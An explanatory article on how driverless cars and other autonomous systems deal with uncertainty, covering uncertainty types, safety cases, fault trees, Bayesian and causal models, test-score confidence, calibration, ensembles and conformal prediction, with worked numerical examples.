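# How autonomous systems handle uncertainty, and why their safety depends on field feedback and upgrades

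## What kinds of uncertainty does an autonomous system face?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides and acts for long periods without a human operator. Driverless cars are the best-known example; others include drones, underwater vehicles and many industrial and household robots. These machines work from incomplete information, and so do the engineers who must judge whether the machines are safe enough to release.

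A driverless car is approaching a delivery van parked on a residential street, and a pedestrian may be about to step out from behind the van. The car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) scan the street, and perception software turns their readings into an internal model that includes the van, the free lane and an area no sensor can reach. Decision software uses the model to predict how the scene may develop and choose a plan, such as slowing down and moving over, which the brakes and steering carry out. The cycle then repeats with new readings. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, calls this pattern "sense-understand-decide-act". The decision software gets all its information about the street from the model, so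 even a perfect planner won't account for a pedestrian the model leaves out.

Uncertainty arises at every step of the cycle. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) classifies it by where it arises. The environment is unpredictable because nobody can know whether someone will walk out. Observation is imperfect because every sensor has a limited field of view, limited resolution and some noise. The technical system that interprets the readings contains models that may be wrong. The van creates uncertainty in all three places. A better camera would help with glare, but the van's steel sides would still block its view.

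### Harm without a broken part

Car makers already had a standard for parts that fail, ISO 26262 from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit in a brake controller.

But the car beside the van can hit a pedestrian even when every part is working. Its camera may meet its specification exactly and still miss a child against low sun. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard under the name safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. Ahmad Adee defines two terms in a doctoral thesis on how well existing safety analysis copes with such hazards. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even though no part has failed. A triggering condition is a circumstance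 in operation that turns this weakness into hazardous behaviour. Harm requires both, so a detector that misses half-hidden people is harmless on an empty motorway but may kill someone in a street full of parked vans. Adee objects that ISO 21448 offers several methods of searching for triggering conditions but no argument that the search is ever complete. The objection is fair, though it is hard to see what such an argument would look like for a public road.

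Engineers can shrink the search by designing the machine for a stated set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), which covers such things as types of road, weather, speeds and times of day. A robotaxi operator might begin with mapped city streets, dry weather and speeds below 50 km/h. These limits exclude black ice but not the van or whatever is behind it, because an ODD doesn't specify everything the machine may meet on the street. Troubitsyna and colleagues also report that experts at the seminar found the industry's ODDs poorly specified and inconsistent, and saw a need for a common view of how much risk is acceptable when a vehicle leaves its ODD.

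All of this affects the safety case, which is a structured, reviewable argument that the system is acceptably safe, supported by evidence and stated assumptions. A safety case for the car might claim that it always slows enough beside an obstruction to stop for anyone who emerges. That claim would rest on test results, a calculation of braking distance and several assumptions, such as how fast a person can step out. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the case can be wrong without anyone noticing. In December 2025, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti still saw gaps to close before AI-based autonomous systems could reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, they claimed only that their proposed extensions "may go some way" towards reducing those gaps.

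### Aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty

A safety case and a car's internal picture of the street both depend on models, and a model can be wrong in more than one way. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2020), Gansch and Adee, who both worked at the car supplier Bosch, built a classification of uncertainties on this observation. They explained it with a toy universe that contains only two planets.

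The randomness in a model of planetary motion comes at least as much from the choice of model as from the planets. If each planet is treated as a point with mass, Newton's laws give a deterministic model that predicts every later position from the starting positions and velocities. An astronomer could also ignore the laws, record the planets' positions many times, and build a probabilistic model of the chance of finding a planet in a given region of space. Both models are sound, but Newton's is suited to predicting a satellite's path and the statistical one to estimating the risk of a meteor impact.

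*Aleatory uncertainty* is the randomness that remains within a chosen probabilistic model however much data one collects. For example, an astronomer using a statistical model of a planet's position can't tell from it exactly where the planet is now, even if the probabilities are known exactly. How much randomness remains depends on the model. An engineer who predicts whether a pedestrian will cross from past counts alone has chosen to treat the crossing as random, and a model that also used the person's gait might remove some of the randomness.

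*Epistemic uncertainty* is a known lack of knowledge about a model's parameters or accuracy, which more data can reduce. If the planets are lumpy, with uneven surfaces and unevenly distributed mass, Newton's laws still hold, but the point-mass model becomes inexact. Summing the attraction over each whole body would correct the model, but that requires knowing how the mass is distributed. In the statistical model, the observed frequencies similarly differ from the true probabilities, and the difference tends to shrink as observations accumulate.

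Cars provide everyday examples of epistemic uncertainty. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) uses a car whose mass engineers know only to be between 950 and 1,050 kg. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses wheel diameters, which the car needs to measure its speed. The estimate is poor at start-up and improves with measurement. The person behind the van is another example. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis on learned driving models, counts hidden objects as epistemic because there is only one outcome. Someone is either there or not, and the car lacks the observation that would settle it.

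*Ontological uncertainty* is ignorance of something relevant that the model leaves out, often called an unknown unknown. In the planet example, a third planet might pull on the other two so that they move in a way neither model allows. More observations of the usual kind will not fix the models. Someone has to suspect the third planet and add it to both. Adee cites Volvo's report that its system for detecting large animals could not detect kangaroos in Australia because they move irregularly. A list of road users that is complete at release can also go out of date. Adee mentions electric scooters, which were absent from traffic a decade earlier.

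Gansch and Adee combine the three kinds of uncertainty in the example of an imaginary camera that sorts objects into cars and pedestrians. They give the next object a 60 per cent chance of being a car, 30 per cent of being a pedestrian and 10 per cent of being something outside the list. This spread represents aleatory uncertainty. The camera labels real cars and pedestrians correctly 90 per cent of the time, and Gansch and Adee set aside a further 5 per cent for their own doubt about which label it would give. That doubt is epistemic, and more testing would reduce it. The entry for unlisted objects represents ontological uncertainty, and the camera reports nothing for 70 per cent of those objects. By these figures, unlisted objects make up a tenth of encounters but nearly two-thirds of the cases in which the camera misses an object entirely. The numbers are illustrative, and one row of the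 published table does not add up to one, so the ratio is not a guide to real cameras. It is also odd to assign a 10 per cent probability to things that nobody has thought of.

### Four means of coping

Gansch and Adee, two Bosch engineers, divided the means of dealing with uncertainty into prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting. They took these four categories from earlier work by Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues on dealing with computer faults.

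Prevention means avoiding uncertainty in the first place, through a simple architecture with few unexpected interactions or an operational design domain (ODD) that excludes narrow streets with parked vans. Removal means finding out what the engineers do not know, which safety analysis can expose before release and field observation can expose afterward. Tolerance means accepting that some uncertainty will remain and designing the system to cope with it, using sensors with overlapping fields of view or learned components that output a measure of their own uncertainty. Forecasting means estimating how much uncertainty is left and how much more will turn up later. Someone has to make this estimate before approving a release.

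Gansch and Adee would try prevention first, since an uncertainty that never enters the system needs no further treatment. Prevention is limited on public roads, because a self-driving taxi that avoided every street with a parked van could not take passengers to many of their destinations.

Gansch and Adee's most important claim is that ontological uncertainty is mainly responsible for the "long tail" of rare events that makes driverless cars so hard to validate. They argue that tolerance hardly copes with it, because engineers can build only a limited amount of knowledge into a machine. If two cameras are trained on the same list of road users and the list omits kangaroos, neither will recognize one. Removal during use suits this uncertainty better, because engineers can extend the model after the system meets something new in the field. Yet Gansch and Adee also write that a system needs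 tolerance to cope with unforeseen scenarios, which seems to conflict with this argument. Perhaps both statements hold because redundant sensors can limit the harm from a surprise even though they can't add it to the model. An echo from an unidentifiable object in the road is reason enough to brake, but the next car still won't recognize that object. This reasoning rests on a classification and a worked example, and Gansch and Adee offer no fleet data to support it.

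Many researchers distinguish only two kinds of uncertainty. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the division into aleatory and epistemic uncertainty as the common one. On this view, not suspecting that a planet exists is just a severe lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, rates uncertainty on a scale from none, to a lack of knowledge that one is aware of, to a lack of awareness, to an inability to become aware. Burton and Herd also put unknown unknowns at the far end of a graded scale. Adee himself concedes in his thesis that epistemic and ontological uncertainty both come from lack of knowledge.

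Gansch and Adee admit that the border is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness, and that the degree of surprise at new behaviour tells them apart. As a formal expression of surprise they propose conditional entropy, a quantity from information theory. For a system S and a model M it is the average information about S that is still missing once one has M:

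H(S | M) = −Σ p(s, m) log p(s | m)

where the sum runs over all pairs of a system state s and a model state m. But they use the same quantity to characterise epistemic uncertainty, so the mathematics does not draw the line for them. And anyone who wants to calculate it must first list the possible states of the system, when the third planet is on nobody's list.

Their better reply is that the two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies in practice. Further observation and refinement of the existing model can reduce epistemic uncertainty, while ontological uncertainty requires studying the domain afresh and extending the model. A million more pictures of cars and pedestrians may make the camera's 90 per cent figure more precise, but they will never produce a category for kangaroos. This argument is persuasive, and the graded scales hardly contradict it, since Burton and Herd also conclude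 that nobody can manage uncertainty at the far end of the scale from within the system's own perspective.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty "not crucial", because engineers can quantify both and include both in an estimate of risk. That is right for wheel diameters, but engineers cannot quantify a hazard that nobody has entered in the model. Such a hazard can be classed as a third kind of uncertainty or as an extreme form of epistemic uncertainty, but either way it needs its own procedure.

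### The fast loop and the slow loop

It also matters who lacks the knowledge. Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, separate what is unknown to the engineers from what is unknown to the vehicle. The car doesn't know about the pedestrian behind the van, but its engineers foresaw such pedestrians and could design it to allow for them. Everyone in Australia knew about kangaroos, but the detector still failed on them.

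The car can often resolve its uncertainty about a particular street through a fast internal control loop of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. For example, as the car draws level with the van, its sensors reach the area behind the van, which removes the uncertainty about what is there.

A slower loop runs between the organisation developing the system and the machine in the field. Gansch and Adee describe it in terms of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, with the organisation as the controller and the vehicle in its environment as the controlled system. Engineers observe by studying the domain, and later through prototypes and field reports. They act by building and deploying a version of the system, then observe again. A theorem from the cybernetician Ross Ashby holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A company's model is partly in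 diagrams and fault trees and partly in people's heads. If it leaves out kangaroos, every car the company builds may have the same gap, however well the fast loop runs.

A new version takes time, and sometimes the organisation cannot wait for it. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) argues that a good safety culture requires processes for grounding the whole fleet in severe cases until engineers have mitigated the problem.

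Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2022 that the car industry had not taken the slow loop seriously enough. He said it had kept up the convenient fiction that a vehicle was safe for life from the day of sale, so every defect found later came as bad news. This tempted companies to deny or play down evidence of danger, since recalls are expensive and bring blame. He wanted engineers to work with field reports every day, guided by safety performance indicators (measured quantities tied to claims in the safety case). He did not expect machines to take over this task by adapting on the road, because the need to protect life limits how far anyone can rely on real-time adaptation.

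The Dagstuhl seminar, which Koopman helped to organise, took a similar position two years later. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, the participants agreed that autonomous systems in the real world will always face unknown unknowns, and that a lack of knowledge can lead to unjustified confidence in a system's safety. Engineers therefore have to update the safety case as the system and its surroundings change, and the assessment of whether a vehicle is "safe enough" must continue for as long as it operates. The participants wanted this assessment to draw on more than crashes, because a misclassified object or a badly planned path can matter for safety even when it has no visible consequences. If the car's software labels the pedestrian behind the van as a shadow but the car happens to pass her safely, the error won't appear in any accident report.

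## Which uncertainties are modelled before release, and how?

Field evidence can only correct decisions that engineers have already made. Before release, they choose the car's sensors, set the limits of its ODD, write its safety requirements and decide whether it may go on the road. Each decision depends on quantities they know only roughly.

Suppose the car must notice pedestrians who cross in front of a low sun. A second camera would help little, because the sun dazzles both cameras at the same time. It doesn't dazzle radar. To compare the two designs, engineers need to know how often the backup sensor fails when the main camera has already failed. Separate tests of each sensor don't measure this.

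Setting the limits of the ODD takes similar knowledge. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how much sensor noise a learned driving planner tolerates. A single noise limit for all conditions was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios, so the paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario, with a confidence interval. It also proposes a cap on the share of severe errors, because two kinds of noise can push the planned path off course by the same average amount while one causes mostly trivial errors and the other mostly dangerous ones.

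Writing the safety requirements is harder, because engineers may not know what to require. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call this specification uncertainty. It includes doubt about what counts as safe behaviour in every reasonably foreseeable situation, and about whether the engineers' understanding of the ODD is complete. It also includes disagreement over how much risk is tolerable, which affects the decision to release. ISO 21448 calls for an argument that unknown triggering conditions are unlikely enough, but Burton and McDermid point out that it gives no guidance on how to set that threshold. A company that calculates its risk correctly may therefore have no agreed limit to compare it with.

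### From a triggering condition to harm

The calculation itself can be short. Let T be the event that the car meets a triggering condition in a given kilometre, here a pedestrian crossing against a low sun. Let M be a miss by the main camera, and N a failure to recover, perhaps because the backup misses her too or the brakes come on too late. Then

P(harm per km) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(N | T, M)

where the vertical bar means "given". With invented numbers, the car meets the condition in 1 of every 1,000 km, the camera misses the pedestrian in 1 per cent of those cases, and the car fails to recover in 10 per cent of the misses. The product is one harmful event per million kilometres. If the company has set a limit of one per four million, the design is four times over it.

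The first number is probably the least certain, because it depends on the city, the season and the hours of service. Only that number varies in the table, and every row assumes the same car.

| Kilometres per triggering condition | Harmful events per million km | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 8 times |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 times |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | equal |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 times |

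Suppose the engineers think that one in 500 and one in 10,000 are equally likely. The average of the two results is 1.05 events per million kilometres, close to the original estimate, but the design is either far over the limit or comfortably within it, and the engineers don't know which. This uncertainty is epistemic, as defined in the previous section. They can reduce it by counting pedestrians in low sun, which takes far less driving than waiting for crashes.

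They could also change the design so that their decision holds across the whole plausible range, which is more useful than a better estimate of the middle of that range. If a radar reduced the recovery failure rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, even the worst row of the table would fall to 0.2 events per million kilometres, just inside the limit.

This analysis covers only one triggering condition. A real car faces many, and their risks add up, so four conditions that each just met the limit would together pose four times the allowed risk. The total also leaves out any condition that nobody has thought of, however dangerous it is.

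### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Safety engineers have long used fault trees for this kind of reasoning. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as hitting a pedestrian, and works down through its causes until it reaches basic events that the engineers don't break down further. Yes/no gates connect the levels. An AND gate passes the fault upward only if all its inputs have occurred, and an OR gate passes it if at least one has.

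A fault tree can reproduce the multiplication above by putting the three events under an AND gate, as long as the events are independent or the tree uses the right conditional probabilities. The result can be wrong when one circumstance affects several events. Suppose the backup is a second camera, and the 10 per cent figure for failures to recover comes from tests in all kinds of weather. In low sun, that camera might fail in half the cases. The true rate in low sun would then be five harmful events per million kilometres, twenty times the limit, but the tree would still give a rate of one.

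Gansch and Adee object to fault-tree gates because a gate's inputs fully determine its output, whereas low sun only makes a camera more likely to miss someone. They add that a method built around failures leaves little room for human behaviour or for the performance of parts that work as designed. Probabilistic extensions of fault trees exist, but they consider these too limited for the uncertain relationships in complex systems. Burton and McDermid agree that fault trees are no longer sufficient, because some hazards arise from interactions that nobody could predict from the parts.

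Gansch and Adee propose a Bayesian network instead. This is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from a parent to a child that depends on it. Every node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. The probability of a complete situation is the product of the matching table entries:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

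In the low-sun example, the node for the sun would have arrows to both cameras, and the second camera's table would contain the 50 per cent figure for low sun. Gansch and Adee recommend using shared parents to find common causes that defeat a redundant design.

Combining the network with evidence theory lets engineers assign probability to a set of outcomes when they can't divide it among the members. For the imaginary camera, the 5 per cent set aside for the modellers' own doubt goes to the set "car or pedestrian", which is not one of the camera's outputs. The chance that a pedestrian gets the correct label is therefore at least 0.90, which evidence theory calls the belief, and at most 0.95, the plausibility. The chance that a pedestrian doesn't get the correct label is between 0.05 and 0.10. If that range went into the chain from trigger to harm, the result would also span a factor of two,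 rather than appear to be a single well-measured number.

A Bayesian network needs a great many probabilities. The table for a node with five parents of three states each has 243 rows, and the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of parents. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that large networks become cumbersome, though they point to techniques for reducing the work. Test data won't fill most of those rows, so experts have to estimate them, and putting their guesses in a Bayesian network doesn't make them more accurate.

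### Models of the operating context

The rate of triggering conditions depends on where and when the car drives, so engineers also need a model of its surroundings. The simplest model is a list of attributes with their permitted values. ISO 34503 defines a common hierarchy of attributes for describing an ODD, and OpenODD, from the automotive standards association ASAM, is meant to make these descriptions readable by software.

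*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) gives a small example with seven attributes: time of day (four values), road condition (five), sky (three), and the presence or absence of fog, rain, reflections and shadows. These values allow 960 combinations, though some, such as rain from a clear sky, are hardly possible. Testers often settle for covering all 167 pairs of values. A few dozen well-chosen pictures could do that without showing a foggy evening on an icy road.

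Engineers can use an attribute list to check whether tonight's conditions are inside the ODD and to find combinations missing from the test data. The list doesn't show how often each combination occurs, but engineers can estimate that with a Bayesian network of the context. Suppose a fleet drives 2 per cent of its kilometres in fog and 30 per cent in darkness. If fog and darkness were independent, the cars would meet both on 0.6 per cent of kilometres. But if three-quarters of the foggy kilometres are at night, the figure is 1.5 per cent, two and a half times as high. An error of that size in P(T) would carry over directly to the estimate of harm.

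A network fitted to past driving is still unreliable for some questions engineers ask, such as what would happen if a software fault kept the car from slowing down in fog. The cars normally slow down when fog is thick, so most of the foggy kilometres that the fleet drove at 80 km/h come from thin fog, and they make fast driving in fog look safer than it is. These records give P(collision | fog, speed = 80), but the engineers need P(collision | fog, do(speed = 80)), where "do" means that the speed is set regardless of its usual causes.

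Jie Zou, a researcher at the University of York, discusses this distinction between prediction and intervention in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026), drawing on Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. In her example, a predictive model may learn that poor visibility is associated with more collisions, but a safety argument also has to establish how risk changes when visibility gets worse or the sensors degrade.

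A structural causal model uses an equation to compute each variable from its direct causes and a random term. The engineer finds out what happens at 80 km/h by replacing the equation for speed with the value 80 and recalculating everything that depends on speed, while the fog stays as thick as it usually is. An ordinary Bayesian network might give the same answer if the engineer added fog density to it, but its arrows need not run from cause to effect, so the engineer can't tell from the network that density is the variable to add.

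*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and York colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. Its models combine causal links, probabilities and explicit constraints in a machine-checkable form to define the circumstances in which a system can operate safely. The paper illustrates the method by analysing hazards and deriving safety requirements for driving. The low-sun chain shows roughly how such a requirement can be derived. If a triggering condition occurs every 1,000 km and recovery fails in 10 per cent of misses, a limit of one harmful event per four million kilometres allows the camera to miss at most 0.25 per cent of the pedestrians. If the car also has to operate in conditions where recovery fails more often, the camera must miss a smaller share.

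Burton and colleagues recommend causal models because they allow more rigorous statements about whether a set of safety requirements is complete and consistent. That seems right for consistency, but a model can only show completeness relative to the variables it includes. A model of Australian roads that omits kangaroos could pass every check. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that well-calibrated probabilities cannot by themselves make up for missing variables, omitted relations or a wrong structure. There is also little practical experience to draw on. Howard and Kunze, who are trying to adapt structural causal models to autonomous vehicles, note that such models have had only limited use there.

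### How far to trust a test score

The camera's miss rate is itself uncertain because it comes from tests. Engineers usually report recall, the share of the objects present that the detector finds. A detector that finds 99 of 100 pedestrians has a recall of 99 per cent. This result applies to the road only if the test labels are right and the test pictures resemble what the car will meet.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic, a calculus for reasoning with uncertain evidence, to evaluate the safety requirements of a learned component. In an invented example, a detector must reach a recall of 98 per cent. It passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, so its measured recall is 99.5 per cent. With so many tests, there is little statistical doubt about that figure, and the detector appears to meet the requirement easily.

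Subjective logic replaces the percentage with an opinion made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to one. From r successes and s failures,

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

W is usually 2, so that with no evidence at all the uncertainty is one. The 40,000 tests give b = 0.99495, d = 0.00500 and u = 0.00005. To turn the opinion back into a single expected value, one adds part of the uncertainty to the belief:

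E = b + a·u

Here a is the base rate, the probability one would assign with no evidence, often 0.5. The same numbers define a beta distribution over the possible values of the true recall, from which engineers can calculate a 95 per cent interval.

The doubts about the test data enter as a second opinion. Herd and Burton treat it like trust in a witness. If t is the belief that the test data are sound, then

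b′ = t·b, d′ = t·d, u′ = 1 − b′ − d′

Any reduction in belief or disbelief is added to uncertainty. Bad labels weaken the test as evidence that the detector is good, but they don't prove that the detector is bad.

Suppose the engineers doubt some of the labels and aren't sure how representative the pictures are, so they set t at 0.985. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected recall falls from 99.5 to about 98.8 per cent. That is still above the target, but the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is now below it. Although the detector's test results have not changed, the uncertainty has risen to about 0.015, as large as it would be after only about 130 tests with perfect data. Even 130 successes in a row would not rule out a recall below 98 per cent.

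Herd and Burton worked through a similar case with a network they had trained to recognise German traffic signs. It found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98 per cent. The small sample alone put the lower end of their interval at 95.6 per cent. Allowing for calibration errors, meaning mismatches between the network's confidence and its accuracy, lowered this to 94 per cent. Assumed gaps in the coverage of the ODD lowered it much further, to about 70 per cent at 90 per cent coverage. They concluded that a cautious engineer should assume a recall of at most 94 per cent.

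Label errors may call for even more caution. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that the software often fails on the same cases that people find hard to label, so one can't assume that wrong labels are spread evenly over easy and hard pictures. It cautiously assumes that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure. If 1 per cent of the labels were wrong, that would raise the failure rate by up to one percentage point, twice the 0.5 per cent recorded in the 40,000 tests.

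One objection is that these calculations present judgement as measurement, since someone chose the 0.985, even though the 200 failures came from tests. *Uncertainty Entangled; Modelling Safety Assurance Cases for Autonomous Systems* (Mjeda and Botterweck, 2020) contains an example of how easily such figures lose their meaning. Its illustrative safety argument for toy robot cars assigns a belief of 0.9 to the claim that all mitigations are identified and sufficient, and 0.1 to the claim that the response to faults includes feedback to an accident log. The paper's notation requires the two values to add up to one, although both claims could be true.

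The more careful calculations also have weak points. In the example with 40,000 tests, most of the fall in expected recall comes from the base rate of 0.5, which assumes a 50 per cent chance of success where evidence is missing. With a base rate of 0.9, the expected recall would stay above 99.3 per cent. The traffic-sign example contains a slip, since Herd and Burton's formula gives an uncertainty about calibration of roughly 0.004, not the printed 0.0002. They acknowledge that only further empirical work can establish how well their distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

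One alternative avoids assigning a probability to the argument as a whole. Engineers list the reasons to doubt a claim and count how many they have eliminated. A count of three out of five records their progress and does not mean the claim has a 60 per cent chance of being true. The count is a more modest measure than a probability, but engineers can't combine it with a measured recall or use it to estimate harm.

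The best argument for using these numbers is that they expose assumptions the engineers were already making. A safety case that reports 99.5 per cent recall without allowing for doubts about the test data has in effect set t, the trust placed in that data, to one. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) makes the allowance explicit. It takes a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, then adds uncertainty because too little is known about the quality of the dataset. The amount added is a judgement, but a reviewer can see and dispute it, and the company can revise it once the system is in operation.

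This defence is convincing as long as people use the numbers to test an argument and don't read them as the probability that a car is safe. In the example with 40,000 tests, a reviewer who trusted the data at 0.95 instead of 0.985 would get an expected recall of about 97 per cent, already below the target. The engineers would then have to justify more trust in their labels or check them.

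## Can a system measure its own doubt while it runs?

A recall of 98 per cent describes a detector's performance over a whole test set, but the car approaching the parked van needs to estimate how likely its software is to be wrong about the scene in front of it now. Most neural networks already output a number that looks like such an estimate. For example, a detector might label a shape "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.98.

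### Why a confidence score is not a probability

A classification network computes a raw score z for each label. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into confidences:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the labels. The results are positive and add up to one, as probabilities do, but that would be true of any raw scores. If "pedestrian" scores 4 and "shadow" scores 0, the confidence in "pedestrian" is 0.98, whether the network is right about such shapes 98 per cent of the time or 60. Training raises the score of the correct label, and it often goes on raising it after the network already labels nearly all the training pictures correctly.

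A network is *calibrated* if its confidences match how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measure calibration by sorting detections into bins by confidence. In each bin b they compare the average confidence s with the precision π, the share of detections that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share w of all detections:

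ECE = Σ w_b |s_b − π_b|

Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians. It gives 600 of them an average confidence of 0.95, and 540 of these (0.90) are real. It gives the other 400 an average confidence of 0.70, and 240 of these (0.60) are real. The detector is overconfident in both bins, by 0.05 and 0.10, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A detector can have a low ECE without being useful. Since 780 of the 1,000 reports are real, a detector that gave every report a confidence of 0.78 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help the car decide when to brake. ECE also covers only what the detector reports, so it leaves out any pedestrian the detector misses, even though the car may hit her.

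The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number T before the softmax. Engineers choose T using labelled pictures that the network did not train on. With T = 2, the 0.98 above falls to 0.88, and "pedestrian" is still the winning label. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with showing in 2017 that modern networks are often overconfident and that temperature scaling works well on data like the training data. Temperature scaling works much less well on other data.

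### Disagreement between networks

A system can also estimate its doubt by comparing the outputs of several networks, called an ensemble. Engineers train perhaps five networks on the same task from different random starting points and run all five on every picture. The networks tend to agree only where the training data was enough to determine the answer.

Suppose the five networks estimate the probability that a dim shape is a pedestrian as 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05. The average is 0.50. Five networks that each output 0.50 would have the same average, but their outputs would all indicate an ambiguous picture. Entropy, written H, distinguishes the two cases. For a yes/no question, it is zero bits at complete certainty and one bit at 50 per cent.

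disagreement = H(average probability) − average of the networks' H

The five networks that all output 0.50 have a disagreement of 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the other five, it is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits. Researchers usually treat the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the rest of the total uncertainty as aleatory.

Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. Engineers normally disable it after training, but if they leave it on, each run on the same picture uses a slightly different network, and they can measure the spread of the results. The car stores only one network but still has to run all or part of it several times per picture. To save more, *GroupEnsemble* (2026) puts five groups of "object queries" inside a single detector, with each query standing for one possible object.

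The networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake, just as two cameras can when both are trained on the same incomplete list of road users. Ensembles also need a lot of computing and offer no statistical guarantee, according to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022).

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee, and it works with any model. As *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out, the engineers fix the level of confidence first and the method widens or narrows the prediction to match, which reverses the usual order.

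Suppose a network estimates the distance to pedestrians, and the engineers want a range that contains the true distance 90 per cent of the time. They take 199 calibration cases that the network did not train on and for which they know the true distance. For each case they compute an error score, which in this example is the absolute difference between the estimate and the true distance. *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization* (2025), a paper about databases, gives the general rule for the next step, which is to add one infinite score to the list and take the quantile for the chosen level. The list now has 200 scores, and 90 per cent of 200 is 180, so the threshold is the 180th smallest score. If that score is 1.4 m and the network estimates 20 m, the range is 18.6 to 21.4 m.

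The guarantee follows from a short argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. Therefore

P(new error ≤ 180th smallest calibration score) ≥ 180/200 = 0.90

The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the 200 cases carries no information. The argument holds however good or bad the network is, but a poor network gets a wide range.

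For a target of 99.9 per cent, the threshold would be the 200th score, which is infinite, so the range would include every possible position of the pedestrian. A finite range at that level needs at least 999 calibration cases, and one that fails only once in a million needs at least 999,999.

The 90 per cent is also an average, both over the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn and over driving conditions. With one particular set of 199 cases, the true coverage will usually be between about 86 and 94 per cent. Coverage can vary more between driving conditions. Suppose that 900 of the next 1,000 pedestrians appear in clear weather and 100 in fog, and that the range misses the true distance for 45 of the first group and 55 of the second. Coverage is then 90 per cent overall, but 95 per cent in clear weather and only 45 per cent in fog.

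On a day of constant fog, coverage would be 45 per cent. This would not formally break the guarantee, because its condition would no longer hold. Engineers could calibrate separately for fog, but they would need enough foggy cases, and the car would have to recognise fog.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested the effect by adding noise to handwritten digits and small photographs, with a coverage target of 80 per cent. With a threshold set on clean pictures, coverage fell further below the target as the noise increased. The paper's remedy adjusts the threshold using unlabelled noisy pictures. This reduced the shortfall, but conservatively, by making the sets of possible labels larger.

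### Calibration when conditions change

Driving conditions change far more than this. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures and tested them on 3,134 pictures of fog, rain, snow and night (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*). The largest fall in accuracy, 62.9 per cent, came at night. Detectors from the fast, widely used YOLO family had the lowest calibration error. DETR, a transformer-based detector, kept on average only 69 per cent of its clear-weather accuracy.

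Differences between cameras and streets may explain part of the losses that Mahin and colleagues attribute to weather and light alone, because the clear pictures come from one dataset and the others from another. Some groups are also very small, with only 22 trucks at night and 23 buses in fog.

Corrections made after training are also unreliable when conditions change. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), they improved a network's calibration when the pictures were mildly corrupted but could worsen it under severe changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reported similar results with satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one model had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. This isn't surprising, since engineers choose T on clear pictures and the method doesn't adjust it when clouds appear.

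Ensembles helped only partly in the same test and left a large calibration error. An output layer based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that produces its own uncertainty estimate, did better and roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* describes a more encouraging result for ensembles from an influential 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that they stay calibrated when the data change.

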